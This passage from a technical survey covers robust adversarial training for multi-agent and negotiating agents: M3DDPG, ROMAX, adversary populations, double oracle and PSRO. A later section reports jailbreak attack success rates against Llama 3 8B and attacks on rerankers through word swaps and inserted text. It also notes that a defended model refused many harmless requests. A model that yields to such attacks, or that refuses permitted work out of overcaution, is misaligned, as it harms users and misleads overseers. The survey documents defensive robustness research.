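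When the step size α is zero, M3DDPG is the same as MADDPG. If α is very small, the imagined opponents barely differ from the current ones and the agent gains little robustness. If it is too large, the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the payoff where the step lands, and the agents may fail to learn. Li and colleagues also found that a constant α made training unstable, because the scale of the gradients changes during learning. They fixed the length of the step instead, or in harder environments made it proportional to the size of the opponent's action. They chose α by trying 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

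They tested M3DDPG in four small two-dimensional games:

- In covert communication, one agent sends another a coded message while an opponent listens in.
- In keep-away, two agents try to reach a landmark and push away an opponent that wants to occupy it.
- In physical deception, two agents know which of two landmarks is the target and spread out so that the opponent can't tell.
- In predator-prey, three slow agents chase a faster one.

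In all four games, teams did best when they had trained with M3DDPG and faced a MADDPG opponent, and worst when they had trained with MADDPG and faced an M3DDPG opponent. Li and colleagues then froze the teams and trained new opponents from scratch to minimise the teams' reward. The M3DDPG teams did better against these new opponents in every game.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to M3DDPG. In *ROMAX*, Sun, Kim and How (2021) repeated the predator-prey test with the roles reversed, freezing the prey and training new predators. M3DDPG and MADDPG performed about equally. In the physical deception task, M3DDPG's overall score was slightly below MADDPG's. Sun, Kim and How suspected that a step size tuned for one task doesn't suit another.

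In *SAJA*, Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) attacked trained predators by slightly altering both their observations and their actions. Depending on how many predators were attacked, the M3DDPG team lost 3.85% to 6.55% of its reward and the undefended MADDPG team lost 2.64% to 5.44%. When all three were attacked, each team's reward fell from about 135 to about 127. M3DDPG's training gave no visible protection in this test, but the attack differed from the kind it is designed to resist, and Guo and colleagues had to adapt the algorithm to a shared critic.

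### Why one step is not the worst case

Suppose the agent's payoff depends on the opponent's action a as follows:

$$Q(a)=a^4-2a^2+0.3a.$$

The opponent currently plays 0.5. The slope there is −1.2, so increasing a hurts the agent.

| Opponent's move | Resulting action | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0.50 | −0.29 |
| One step, α = 0.01 | 0.51 | −0.30 |
| One step, α = 0.1 | 0.62 | −0.44 |
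| One step, α = 1 | 1.70 | 3.08 |
| Many small steps downhill | 0.96 | −0.71 |
| True worst case | −1.04 | −1.31 |

The smallest step changes almost nothing. The largest jumps over the valley and lands on an action that is far better for the agent than the current one, so the agent would be training against an opponent that helps it. Even a search that takes many small downhill steps stops at a value of −0.71. The deeper valley is on the other side of a hump near a = 0.08, and an opponent that starts at a = 0.5 and only moves downhill can't cross it.

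The payoff after one step is therefore never lower than the true minimum, and it may be much higher. As Sun and colleagues point out, training an agent to raise this number doesn't guarantee that the true worst case will improve. An agent could raise its one-step payoff from −0.44 to zero and still have a true worst case of −1.31. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation and warn that their agents might behave poorly against opponents with drastically different strategies.

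In trade, however, a more thorough search can make the opponent less useful. A seller that keeps raising its price to hurt the buyer eventually makes no sales, and the buyer learns nothing from it, as with the seller that refuses every offer. A single short search step produces a slightly tougher seller that still makes sales. A builder who improves the search will therefore probably also need a rationality requirement.

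### Certified bounds

Sun and colleagues replace the gradient step with a calculation that can't overestimate the minimum. Their critic is built from simple units that output x = max(0, z) for an input z. The kink at zero is what makes the exact minimum hard to find. If z lies between ℓ, which is negative, and h, which is positive, convex relaxation replaces the kinked line with the triangle that encloses it:

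$$x\ge 0,\qquad x\ge z,\qquad x\le \frac{h\,(z-\ell)}{h-\ell}.$$

These constraints are all linear, so a computer can minimise the relaxed network's output efficiently. The relaxed network allows everything the real one does and more, so its minimum is a lower bound on the agent's estimated payoff. The agent can then be trained to raise this bound.

The floor can be lower than the true minimum. Interval bounding, a cruder technique that ROMAX uses as part of its calculation, shows why. In the polynomial, if a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then a⁴ is at least 0.03, −2a² is at least −0.72, and 0.3a is at least 0.12. These add up to a floor of −0.57, although the true minimum over this range is −0.41, because the terms reach their lowest values at different actions. If a can be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5, the floor drops to −4.95, far below the true minimum of −1.31. The narrow range misses the deep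 valley, but widening it to include the valley makes the bound too loose to guide training.

ROMAX searches only within 0.1 of the opponents' current actions. It also trains the actor on a weighted average of the ordinary estimate and the lower bound, because the bound can be very loose early on. The certificate applies to the critic's estimate of the payoff, so it doesn't help if the critic is wrong about unfamiliar opponents.

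ROMAX did well within these limits. Sun and colleagues added up each method's rewards in both roles against opponents from all three methods. In predator-prey, ROMAX scored −0.05, M3DDPG −1.53 and MADDPG −2.19. In physical deception, ROMAX scored −0.81, M3DDPG −1.55 and MADDPG −1.46. The frozen ROMAX prey also kept the highest reward against newly trained predators. Each training iteration took only 8% longer than with MADDPG.

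### Several adversaries instead of one

An adversary with its own network has a different weakness. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot learning to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean that way and may fall when the wind stops or reverses. Standard methods can randomize the force around one average, but this hardly helps. The wind is still nearly predictable if the spread is narrow, and the robot learns that gusts cancel out if it is wide. The robot needs to prepare for a strong, steady wind from either side, which a distribution with a single peak can't represent.

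Their solution is to train n adversaries and choose one at random for each episode:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u(\pi,\sigma_i).$$

Each adversary learns only from its own episodes. If the robot adapts to one, another can do better by pushing in a different direction. The objective doesn't reward the adversaries for being different, so their variety comes from random starting weights and noise in training.

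Vinitsky and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots, with adversaries that could alter the robot's movements by up to a quarter of its maximum. Agents trained against one adversary scored well against it but far worse against adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against three did about as well against unfamiliar adversaries as against their own. The table gives average scores in eight simulations with altered friction, which were not used in training.

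| Number of adversaries | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |

The benefit was large for Hopper and barely visible for Ant. The extra adversaries added no running time, because the computer processed them together. But Hopper's scores began to fall with more than three adversaries. Total practice stayed the same, so each adversary got less, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to exploit undertrained opponents.

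They don't know why populations help. The group may approximate the random mixture in the minimax solution, as in the wind example, or it may be more likely to contain one strong adversary. The polynomial illustrates the second possibility. An opponent that starts at a random point between −1.5 and 1.5 and moves downhill finds the deeper valley about 53% of the time. With three such opponents, at least one finds it 89% of the time, and with five, 98%.

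### Regularisation instead of an adversary

A builder can also leave out the adversary and add a penalty that makes the agent harder to disturb. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) does this for teams in which some members might malfunction or turn hostile. It argues that M3DDPG and ROMAX can make agents too pessimistic, because they treat every other agent as an adversary. Its own method, MIR3, trains the team in normal conditions to maximise

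$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\big[r_t-\lambda\,I(h_t;a_t)\big],$$

where I measures how strongly the agents' actions a depend on the history h of what they have seen and done, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Under certain conditions, this is a lower bound on a combined measure of performance with and without hostile teammates. In trials with real robots, MIR3 beat the best alternative by 14.29%.

These robots share a goal, so the result is weak evidence about trade. The idea has some appeal there, since a buyer that reacts less to refusals would be harder to push into paying more. But a heavy penalty would also make the buyer ignore useful information, such as a low opening price.

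*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) compares several of these approaches on simulated robots. The adversary falsifies the robot's observations within a small limit, so the results apply only loosely to counterparts that take their own actions. The table shows each method's lowest average reward under any of the learned attacks, and its training time on Half-Cheetah as a multiple of ordinary training time.

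| Method | Approach | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-ATLA | Alternating training, adversary picks false observations | 343 | 869 | 222 | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | Alternating training, adversary picks actions to provoke | 1,934 | 615 | 1,624 | 3.9 |
| WocaR-RL | Worst-case critic plus a penalty | −89 | 596 | 185 | 2.1 |
| SA-Reg | Penalty for reacting to small changes in observations | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 | 1.9 |
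| Radial | Convex relaxation of the training loss | 4,028 | 859 | 543 | 2.0 |
| Advis | Convex relaxation plus reweighted past experience | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 | 1.4 |

Andam and colleagues propose Advis, which uses convex relaxation to estimate how likely a disturbed robot would be to take each action. It then reweights episodes it has already collected to estimate the reward under attack, so it needs no second learner. Its robustness came with a lower reward on Hopper when there was no attack, at 2,600 compared with 3,555 for SA-Reg.

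WocaR-RL is the method in the table most similar to M3DDPG. Its critic also assumes the worst next action, but searches for it with 50 gradient steps instead of one. WocaR-RL earned the highest reward of any method on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d without an attack, but the lowest on all three robots under attack. A longer search inside the critic evidently doesn't guarantee a robust agent. However, Andam and colleagues tested each method by itself, whereas earlier work had added SA-Reg's penalty to the other methods.

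### When training goes round in circles

Players of matching pennies who keep switching to their best response go round forever, and learners that take small gradient steps at the same time fare no better. Let x measure how far the agent leans towards heads, from −1 for always tails to 1 for always heads, and let y do the same for the opponent. The agent's expected payoff is xy, and the solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size η, then

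$$x'=x+\eta y,\qquad y'=y-\eta x,$$

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Every step takes the pair further from the solution. When the opponent leans towards heads, the agent moves towards heads to match it. The opponent then shifts to tails, and the agent follows too late. With η = 0.1, a full circle takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further from the solution than it began. The pair keeps spiralling outward until one player reaches a limit.

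If the players take turns, so that the opponent responds to x′ instead of x, they stop drifting outward but keep circling. A penalty on leaning either way can move them toward the 50/50 solution. If each player loses 0.05 times the square of its own lean, their distance from that solution shrinks by about 0.5% a step. In a game whose solution isn't 50/50, the penalty would also shift the point where they settle. The convergence proof for ADV-0 relies on a penalty of this general kind.

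Cycling usually appears in the training curves as repeating waves. The agent's reward rises as it adapts to the opponent and falls as the opponent adapts in turn, and its typical actions, such as a buyer's average opening offer, swing back and forth. Noise from a poor critic is irregular. Averaging several training runs can cancel out the waves, so a flat curve doesn't prove that training is stable. A safer test is to save versions of both sides during training and play the newest agent against old opponents. If it loses to opponents that an earlier version could beat, training is probably cycling.

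Other summary figures can mislead too. *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) measured how much each player in a racing game could still gain by switching to a better response. Two standard algorithms appeared to converge by this measure, but one produced cars that drove in loops and the other cars that often left the track. The search for better responses was presumably too weak to find any.

Karthikeyan and Pant deal with cycles through fictitious play, in which each player trains against the average of its opponent's past policies instead of the latest one. In matching pennies, this average approaches 50/50 even while the players circle under alternating updates. The new policy joins the average with a weight that shrinks each round:

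$$\pi_{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}\,\pi_k+\frac{1}{k+1}\,\mathrm{BR}(\sigma_k),$$

where BR(σ) is a best response to the opponent's average. In practice, the program stores past policies and draws from them at random. DiffFP represents each policy with a diffusion model, which builds an action by gradually removing noise. Such a model can favour several quite different actions, such as passing on the left or the right, where a standard policy has a single peak.

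Karthikeyan and Pant tested DiffFP on close variants of physical deception and predator-prey, comparing it with three other learning algorithms that also used fictitious play, but not with M3DDPG. In the deception game, DiffFP's team won 75% to 79% of games against the other algorithms' adversaries, while the other algorithms' teams won 50% to 63% against DiffFP's adversary. The advantage was less consistent in predator-prey, where DiffFP's prey escaped in 64% to 89% of games and the other algorithms' prey escaped from DiffFP's predators in 66% to 75%.

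## When the opponent's actions are discrete

M3DDPG finds a more damaging action by taking a small gradient step from the opponent's current one. This works for prices, because 80 has close neighbours such as 80.10. But a seller may also have to accept or refuse an offer, pick one of three contracts, or choose one word over another, and these actions have no close neighbours. A computer can store "accept" as (1, 0) and "refuse" as (0, 1), but a gradient step might then produce (0.9, 0.1), which is not an action the seller can take. Li and colleagues note that the theorem behind M3DDPG's updates requires continuous actions. Without a usable gradient, the only sure way to find the worst action is to try them all.

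### Counting the possibilities

*Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage* (2020) writes the exact calculation as

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a_i}\min_{a_{-i}}Q(s',a_i,a_{-i}),$$

where the minimum covers every combination of the other agents' actions. If there are M opponents with B actions each, that makes B^M combinations in every state. Five opponents with ten actions each have 100,000, and ten such opponents have 10 billion.

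An opponent that uses language has far more possible actions. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible messages of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, 10^20 messages would remain.

Sequential decisions also multiply the number of possible policies. Suppose a buyer can make any of ten offers in each of three rounds, and the seller accepts or refuses. The seller can face 1,110 situations, so it has 2^1,110 deterministic policies, or about 10^334. If the buyer's policy is fixed, a program can find the most damaging seller policy without listing them all. It starts with the last round, finds the more damaging reply in each situation, and works backwards, which takes only 2,220 evaluations.

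This shortcut can fail when the adversary can't see the full state of the game. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, point out that finding a best response is then PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is likely to exist.

A builder can shorten the list by excluding actions that make no sense for the opponent. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) finds the actions that are optimal for each agent on its own, then treats all the agents as one centrally controlled adversary limited to those actions, which gives an exact worst case. This restriction resembles Lauffer and colleagues' rationality requirement, but it could rule out the hard bargaining that theirs allows.

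Learning by experience doesn't remove the growth either. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, consider an environment that can change its rules before every episode, as a seller could by switching policies. They prove that over T episodes, any learner can fall short of the best fixed policy by an amount that grows as

$$\sqrt{(|S||A|)^K\,T},$$

with |S| states and |A| actions at each of K steps. For ten states, two actions and five steps, the term in brackets is 3.2 million, so the average shortfall becomes small only after many millions of episodes. Their own algorithm matches this limit up to logarithmic factors.

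### Randomising is a separate problem

An agent can be exploited even when its opponent has only a few actions. Finding the worst reply in rock-paper-scissors only requires comparing three actions, but an opponent that knows a deterministic policy can beat it every round. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that some learning algorithms can represent only deterministic policies. Go, by contrast, has far too many positions to search them all, but an optimal policy never needs to randomise because the players take turns and see the whole board.

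The formula above also fails in matching pennies, because it selects a single action for the agent, while the best worst-case strategy is to play each action with probability 1/2. Littman's minimax-Q avoids this by selecting a probability for each action instead.

An adversary facing a frozen agent doesn't need to randomise. The agent's expected payoff against a mix of actions is an average of its payoffs against the individual actions, so it can't be lower than the lowest of those payoffs. Being predictable becomes a problem for the adversary only when the agent is still learning and can adapt to it.

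### Training the adversary by policy gradient

An action can't change slightly, but its probability can. Suppose the adversary chooses action a in situation s with probability σ_θ(a|s), where θ stands for its network's parameters. If R is the agent's total payoff, then for a single decision

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\sigma_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

The right-hand side contains no derivative with respect to the action. The adversary plays many games and makes an action more likely if the agent did badly after it. For example, suppose the agent is a buyer who gains 20 if the adversary, a seller, accepts, and nothing otherwise. If the seller refuses with probability q, the buyer's expected gain is 20(1 − q). Every small increase in q lowers that gain, so training can raise q gradually.

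The adversary learns only from actions it has tried. If it makes a damaging move once in 10,000 negotiations, a batch of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including it. The adversary may meanwhile settle on a milder form of harm and stop exploring. Two warning signs are an adversary that becomes almost deterministic early in training and repeated runs that find different weaknesses.

Policy gradients can also train the agent directly through self-play. Researchers long considered this unsound for games with hidden information, because the players' policies tend to cycle. Rudolph and colleagues tested that belief in 7,000 training runs on five games, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's marks. Each game has millions of distinct situations but is small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly.

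Rudolph and colleagues found that ordinary policy-gradient methods matched or beat more elaborate algorithms designed for such games in a comparison on five zero-sum games. They gave the ordinary methods a stronger incentive to act randomly than is usual in single-agent problems. This incentive works much like the penalty for favoring heads or tails that keeps players of matching pennies from cycling between strategies. The comparison covers only zero-sum games, four of which are similar, and each run stopped after 10 million steps, so the ranking could change in other games or longer runs.

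### Searching ahead

With a simulator and a frozen copy of the agent, the builder can search for a sequence of moves that makes the agent perform badly. If both sides have ten possible moves on each of six turns, the game has 10^12 possible paths. A deterministic agent makes only one reply in each situation, so the adversary has to examine just 10^6 of them. If the agent randomises, the search has to average over its replies, and the reduction is smaller. The adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs combine search with learning.

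Search takes computing time at every move, and hidden information complicates it. An adversarial seller that could see the buyer's spending limit would find weaknesses that no real seller could exploit, so the search must use only what a real seller would know. The builder should also repeat the test with more computing time for the search. If the agent's score keeps falling, the search hasn't found the worst case.

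### Blending discrete choices

Another approach replaces the discrete choice with a blend during training. The Gumbel-softmax method adds random noise gᵢ to the logarithm of each action's probability pᵢ. The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, which has the convenient property that action i ends up with the highest total exactly pᵢ of the time. Instead of selecting the winner, the method gives every action a share:

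$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log p_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The shares change smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients can pass through them. The temperature τ controls how close the blend is to a choice of a single action. If "accept" scores 1 higher than "refuse" after the noise is added, the shares are 55% and 45% at τ = 5, 73% and 27% at τ = 1, and almost 100% and 0% at τ = 0.1.

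At high temperatures, the adversary trains with blends of actions that it could never take in the real game. Suppose a critic has learned that the buyer earns 20 from an acceptance and 0 from a refusal. Its training data contain no half-acceptances, so it might estimate −15 for one, and the adversary would learn to produce half-acceptances. At low temperatures, the blends are close to real actions, but the gradient is close to zero for most draws and very large for the few near-ties.

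The builder can compute the agent's payoff twice, once with the blended actions and once with the nearest real actions. If the harm disappears with the real actions, the adversary was exploiting the critic. A common variant plays the real action and uses the blend only to calculate the gradient. This keeps impossible actions out of the game, but the gradient is then for a slightly different action from the one played.

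### Double oracle

Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced the double oracle algorithm in 2003 for games with too many actions to list. It keeps a short list of actions for each player and solves the small game that uses only those actions. It then uses an "oracle", which can be any procedure for finding a best response, to search the full game for each player's best response to the opponent's strategy in that solution. If either player has a better action that isn't on its list, the algorithm adds it and repeats.

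Take a zero-sum game with the following payoffs to the agent:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

The agent starts with only A and the opponent with only W. The agent's best response to W is B, which earns 3, and the opponent's best response to A is X, which gives the agent −2. Round 1 adds B and X.

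In the new two-by-two game, B is always better than A, and the opponent's best reply to B is X. The solution is therefore B against X, with a payoff of 0. In the full game, however, the agent could get 2 against X by playing C, and the opponent could reduce B's payoff to −1 by playing Y, so round 2 adds C and Y.

| Stage | Agent's list | Opponent's list | Solution of the small game | Agent's exploitability in the full game |
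|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | W | A against W | 2 |
| After round 1 | A, B | W, X | B against X | 1 |
| After round 2 | A, B, C | W, X, Y | A or C equally often, against X or Y equally often | 0 |

The agent now mixes A and C, and the opponent mixes X and Y. The agent's expected payoff is 0. Switching to D would earn it −1, and if the opponent switched to Z the agent would earn 0.5, so neither player gains by adding an action. The algorithm stops without putting D or Z on a list. The small game also looked solved after round 1, even though Y could still lower the agent's payoff, so the builder has to measure exploitability in the full game.

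The algorithm always finishes when the number of policies is finite, because every round before the last adds at least one new policy, but it can take a very long time. Zhang and Sandholm describe a game in which both players name a number and whoever names the larger one wins 1, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. The solution is for both to name the largest number allowed. But the best response is never more than one above the largest number already on the lists, so that largest number rises by at most one each round. With about a million numbers and a random start, the algorithm would need hundreds of thousands of rounds.

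Sellers that set prices in whole cents might create a similar staircase, since the best reply to a rival's price is often to undercut it by one cent. Zhang and Sandholm report that, in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play even in very large games.

### PSRO

Policy space response oracles (PSRO) extends double oracle to games where finding even one best response is too hard to do exactly. Each item on a list is now a complete policy, such as a neural network that conducts a whole negotiation. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, describe the standard loop:

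1. Play the existing policies against each other and record their average payoffs in a table.
2. Work out how often each player should use each of its policies.
3. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against the others' mixes.
4. Add the new policies and repeat.

Step 3 takes the most computation because every player needs its own training run in every round. Fifty rounds with ten traders would take 500 runs. Bighashdel and colleagues instead collect one batch of games per round and train all the new policies from it. The batch contains few examples of moves that the current policies rarely make, and a best response may depend on those moves. In their tests, adding deliberate exploration during collection gave the best balance of accuracy and efficiency.

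If the learner fails to find a better response, PSRO stops improving, just as it would if it had solved the game. A builder can check for this failure by giving the final best-response search much more training. In experiments by Rudolph and colleagues, the original PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, although it solved one game exactly in some runs.

Language models can also act as the oracle. In *COvolve* (2026), they write both the agent's policies and the environments that challenge it. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) has a model write each new policy as a program that people can read. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the programs the model wrote in a single attempt scored 63.5 overall when it received plain-language descriptions of its opponents and −54.3 when it received their code, though the second score varied enormously between runs. The model could also overfit, writing a program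 that beat one opponent but did badly against rarer ones.

Double oracle's guarantee of a worst-case policy applies to zero-sum games, but researchers have also tried PSRO in bargaining, which is not zero-sum. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) tests a version of PSRO on a game in which players alternate offers and may have outside offers. This version approached equilibrium faster when it trained new policies against a subgame-perfect equilibrium than against an ordinary Nash equilibrium. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes threats a player would not want to carry out, such as a seller's threat to refuse every profitable offer.

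### Why probabilities make the problem easier

Both double oracle and PSRO choose probabilities over a list of policies. When the agent's probabilities x are fixed, the expected payoff xᵀAy is linear in the opponent's probabilities y, so it has no false valleys like the one where the downhill search got stuck in the previous section. For example, if the agent mixes A and C equally, moving the opponent's probability from W to X lowers the agent's payoff steadily from 1 to 0. Each player's possible probabilities also form a convex, closed and bounded set, so von Neumann's theorem applies.

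A simple algorithm can then solve the small game. Multiplicative weights gives each policy s a weight and updates it after every round:

$$w(s)\leftarrow w(s)\,\exp\big(\eta\,u(s,y)\big),$$

where η is a step size and each player uses its policies in proportion to their weights. If both players do this with suitable step sizes, their average play approaches an equilibrium of the small game.

*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) uses linearity to add new policies more efficiently. A policy's total payoff over past rounds equals the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average mix. The algorithm can therefore give a new policy the weight it would have had if it had been included from the start. If two old policies have weights of 2 and 1 and the new one gets a weight of 3, the player uses them 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 of the time. An earlier method would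 reset all three to 1/3, discarding the weights learned so far.

In games including small versions of poker, a variant that gave past results less weight could substantially reduce exploitability compared with both the reset and the full correction. The theoretical guarantee covers only the policies found so far, so an undiscovered policy can still exploit the agent.

Nobody can store a probability for each of 10^94 actions, so a language model represents the probabilities indirectly through its weights, and the payoff is not linear in the weights. The builder also has to estimate payoffs from samples, and halving the error takes four times as many games. If the buyer's profit has a standard deviation of 20 across negotiations, an average over 400 negotiations has a standard error of 1. A PSRO table with 50 policies on each side has 2,500 entries, so filling it to that accuracy would take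 a million negotiations.

### Checking the adversary in Battleship

When nobody can find the exact worst case, a builder can still check whether the adversary is clearly falling short of it. *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains* (Ahuja, 2026) develops such a check using the game Battleship. The agent fires at cells of a grid until it has sunk every hidden ship. The adversary acts only once, when it chooses the probabilities of different ship layouts, much as a supplier might settle its lowest price before a negotiation starts. Ahuja proves that von Neumann's theorem applies to this game when both sides can randomise.

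The experiments began with layouts from hand-written rules. The table shows the average number of shots the agent needed, so lower is better.

| Training layouts | Uniformly random layouts | Spread-out layouts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random only | 90.0 | 100.3 | 10.3 |
| Fixed mixture | 91.3 | 94.5 | 3.1 |
| Alternating blocks of random and harder layouts | 93.3 | 84.4 | −8.9 |

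Training on a mixture cut the difference by more than two-thirds, with little loss of performance on random layouts. But the figure of 100.3 can't be exactly right, because Ahuja also reports an average of 100 for the worst tenth of the same games. The agents were also weak players, since firing at random takes about 95 shots on a standard board with 17 of its 100 cells occupied.

Ahuja then trained an adversary to choose the layouts. Write E_ρ[τ] for the average number of shots a frozen agent needs against the adversary's layouts ρ, and E_U[τ] for its average against uniformly random ones. If no permitted choice of layouts is more than ε shots harder than ρ, then

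$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\tau]-\mathbb{E}_{U}[\tau]\ge-\varepsilon.$$

The adversary can always choose layouts uniformly at random, so a near-optimal adversary can't do much worse than that. A difference of −2 means the adversary is at least two shots short of the worst case. A positive difference doesn't show that the adversary is near-optimal, since far harder layouts may still exist.

In the main experiment, the difference was negative in four of nine rounds, and the lowest value was −2.15. The adversary had trained for only 50,000 steps per round. In a separate comparison, raising this to 200,000 changed one first-round result from −1.42 to 0.10. This fits Ahuja's explanation that the adversary needed more training, but the result comes from a single run.

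The agent should pass a similar test after each update by doing at least as well on its training mixture as before. In one round, it needed 3.38 more shots against the adversary's layouts and 0.88 fewer against random ones. Each type made up half of the mixture, so the update made the agent worse by 1.25 shots on average.

Sampling error limits what these numbers can prove. Ahuja gives a bound on the error in the adversary's test:

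$$T_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n_D}}+T_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n_U}},$$

where T_max is the longest possible game, n_D and n_U are the numbers of test games with each kind of layout, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With a limit of 100 shots, 95% confidence, and the 50 and 100 games that Ahuja used, the bound is about 36 shots. Confirming a difference of three shots would take roughly 9,700 games of each kind. The bound is deliberately cautious, but the signs of the small differences remain uncertain.

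The same check would work for an adversary that plays the seller. If the buyer earns more against the adversary than against last month's ordinary seller, and the adversary could have copied that seller, the adversary needs more training.

### Embeddings or real text

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Developers can therefore treat text as continuous by changing the embeddings directly. In embedding-space training, an algorithm uses the gradient to find small changes that make a bad response more likely, and the model learns to respond well anyway. This avoids searching through possible messages. However, as *MixAT* (2025) points out, the altered embeddings generally don't correspond to real tokens, so the model may be practising against messages that nobody can send.

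Most of the evidence comes from models that learn to refuse harmful requests. *MixAT* compares embedding-space training, training on reworded requests, and a combination that alters the embeddings of reworded requests. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model.

| Training | Reworded requests | Computer-optimised strings | At least one of seven attack types |
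|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 45.0% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Embeddings only | 30.0% | 7.5% | 82.5% |
| Real text only | 2.5% | 52.5% | 70.0% |
| Combined | 0% | 22.5% | 25.0% |

Embedding-space training protected the model well against optimised strings but much less against ordinary rewording. Training on real text protected it better against rewording than against optimised strings. The test used only 40 requests, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points, but the same pattern appeared in the other models tested.

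The attacks used in training also have to be updated as the model changes. When the researchers generated them all in advance, against the original model, the combined method's overall failure rate rose from 25% to 52.5%. Rewording was cheap, and the combined training cost about 8 dollars on one type of processor. Adding optimised strings to a tenth of the training examples raised this to 64 dollars. The combined training also made the model less useful. The original model answered 98% of a set of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, but the trained model answered only 40%. A buying agent with the same fault would turn down honest offers because they looked like tricks.

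*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains the gap by separating two sources of error. The training may search poorly for attacks around each example, or its examples may leave out much of what people write. Embedding-space training mainly addresses the first problem. In tests on Llama 3 8B, it reduced the success rate of optimised strings to 4%, but varied, natural-sounding requests written by another model still succeeded 88% of the time.

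These new requests also worked against the version of *MixAT* that had trained on optimised strings. At least one attack succeeded on 77% of the harmful tasks, compared with 15% in the original study. The two studies used different tasks, but most of the increase probably comes from the new requests, which reached 77% without the other attacks.

Hu and colleagues trained on such natural-sounding requests and also altered their embeddings, which lowered the overall attack success rate to 36%. Without the embedding changes, natural-sounding requests succeeded less often, at 23%, but an attacker who could try many random variations of a request succeeded on 88% of tasks. More varied text also helped. Increasing the number of generated requests per harmful task from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of natural-sounding requests from 54% to 22%.

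Refusing a harmful request is quite different from judging a supplier's offer. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested rerankers, whose task is closer to purchasing. These models sort search results by relevance, much as a buying agent might sort product descriptions. The table shows the average number of word swaps needed to push an irrelevant text to the top, and how often inserting an unrelated sentence raised a relevant text's score.

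| Training | Average swaps needed | Insertions that raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 62 | 21.1% |
| Embeddings | 76 | 20.1% |
| Word swaps | 178 | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 52 | 0.2% |
| Combined | 151 | 0.3% |

Embedding-space training made word swaps slightly harder and barely affected insertions. Training on real text helped much more, but only against the kind of change it included. The combined method protected against both kinds and ranked ordinary search results slightly better than the undefended model, but word swaps still eventually succeeded against it in 94.5% of attempts. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits per attempt and found that smaller limits made the models look more robust than they were.

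## When the opponent's options have no bound

The methods described so far all search for the opponent's most damaging behaviour, but in some games no behaviour is the most damaging. For example, a seller that can add any fee to an invoice can always add a larger one. Unlimited options cause three problems that need different remedies.

The opponent may have infinitely many actions, such as choosing any price between 60 and 100. This is usually harmless because the range has a minimum and a maximum, and nearby prices have similar effects.

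The agent's losses may be unlimited. For example, a trader that has promised to deliver an asset it doesn't yet own can lose any amount, because the price it will have to pay for the asset has no upper limit.

In other cases, nobody may be able to list the opponent's actions. There are only finitely many messages of 20 tokens, so von Neumann's theorem applies to them in principle, even though no one can check them all. New types of contract are harder because the builder can't say what belongs in the set, which leaves the minimum over it undefined.

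### What the existence theorems require

Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved that the order in which the players commit makes no difference to the payoff under three conditions:

- Both sets of options are convex and compact. For a range of prices, compact means that the range has limits and includes them. "Any price below 80" is not compact, because a seller that wants to undercut 80 by as little as possible has no best price.
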